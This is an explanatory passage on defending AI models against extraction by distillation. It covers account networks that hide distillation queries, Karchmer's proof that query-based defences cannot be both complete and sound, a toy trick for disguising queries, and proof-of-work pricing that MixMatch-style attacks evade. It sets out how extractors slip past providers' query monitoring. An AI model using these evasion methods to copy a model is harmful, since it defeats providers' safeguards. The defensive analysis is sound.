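A proxy service can hide this pattern by mixing distillation requests with its other customers' requests, as the network of more than 20,000 accounts did. If each of 20,000 accounts sent 100 requests a day, ten of them for distillation, a reviewer who opened one account would see mostly ordinary questions from several unrelated people. The network would still collect 200,000 training examples a day, or 16 million in 80 days.

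The provider may also have no stored prompts to compare. The biology platform sent its requests through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of queries. The provider can still check requests as they arrive, but it can't search old ones when it later discovers a suspicious template. A customer who uses several cloud companies spreads the evidence out further, since each company sees only the accounts on its own platform. For this reason, Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with cloud companies and other laboratories.

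### The limits of watching queries

Even a provider that could see every query might be unable to guarantee that it would catch an extractor. Karchmer (2022), in *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, studied defences that judge customers by the pattern of their queries. A later version, *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, defines two goals. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and prevents them from copying the model.

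Such a defence can work in principle. If a model is too hard to learn from the kinds of queries honest customers send, the provider can block everyone whose queries look different, and anyone who remains can't learn enough to copy it. The trouble is that an attacker may be able to disguise useful queries as honest ones. A toy model that takes four bits shows the basic trick:

```
hidden rule       answer 1 if exactly one of bits 1 and 3 is 1, otherwise 0
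wanted query      1000

random query      0110     answer 1
flip bit 1        1110     answer 0

The answers differ, so the answer to 1000 is 1.
```

The attacker wants the model's output for 1000 but never sends 1000 as a query. Each query they do send is random on its own. If the two queries come from different accounts, a provider that checks each account separately cannot connect them. A provider that compares queries across all accounts could still notice that these two differ in one place. More elaborate methods add noise and combine many queries to hide such relationships too.

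Karchmer proved that for decision trees, no efficient defence of this kind can be both complete and sound. The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is extremely hard. The problem is to find a hidden rule like the one above from random examples, some of which have the wrong answer.

The result rules out a guarantee, but a provider can still catch many real attackers. It doesn't directly cover language models, where an extractor's queries usually have to be meaningful text rather than random bits. It also concerns defences based only on queries, whereas a provider can also check payments, addresses and identities, which the attacker has to disguise separately.

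### Charging suspicious callers in computing work

Instead of deciding who is an extractor, a provider could make informative answers more expensive. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed charging customers in computing time. Proof of work is a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve but only one to check:

1. The customer sends a query, and the provider estimates how much the answer would reveal about the model.
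2. The provider adds this estimate to the customer's running total and compares the total with what an honest customer would normally reach after the same number of queries.
3. The provider sends a random string and a difficulty, k. The larger the gap between the totals, the higher k is.
4. The customer's computer tries different endings for the string until the hash of the whole begins with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the work.
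5. The provider checks the solution with a single hash and releases the answer.

To estimate how much an answer reveals, Dziedzic and colleagues trained up to 250 small models on the provider's data and had them vote on each query. If nearly all agreed, the answer was predictable and the charge was low. If they disagreed, the answer would reveal more, so the charge was higher.

They tested the method on image classifiers. The table shows the results for a model that recognises handwritten digits.

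| Caller | Images sent | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest customer | Digits | 10,000 | 74 s | 84 s | 98.4% |
| Knockoff attack | Unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 s | 21,283 s | 98.7% |
| MixMatch attack | Digits | 8,000 | 59 s | 67 s | 99.5% |

The puzzles made the Knockoff attack 289 times slower, while the honest customer waited only 14% longer. But the MixMatch attack was also only 14% slower, and it produced the best copy. The method slows down unusual queries, so an attacker who sends ordinary ones waits no longer than an honest customer. Xiaomi, which replayed real customers' conversations, would probably have looked much like an honest user.

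Even the penalty for the Knockoff attack was only about six hours of computing. A large laboratory could easily spare that, and it could solve the puzzles for different queries in parallel. The puzzles would have to take much more computing to deter a company that trains language models. Training hundreds of voting models would also take far more computing for a language model than for a digit classifier, and the provider would need another way to measure how much a long written answer reveals.

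Each running total covers only one account, so an attacker with an account network can keep every total low by spreading the queries over a thousand accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the difficulty on each query alone, so that splitting the queries would give no advantage, but they left this for future work.

For a paid API, a provider could get a similar effect more simply by raising the price of suspicious queries. The advantage of proof of work is that an attacker can't get past it with a stolen credit card, although they can still solve the puzzles on hijacked computers.
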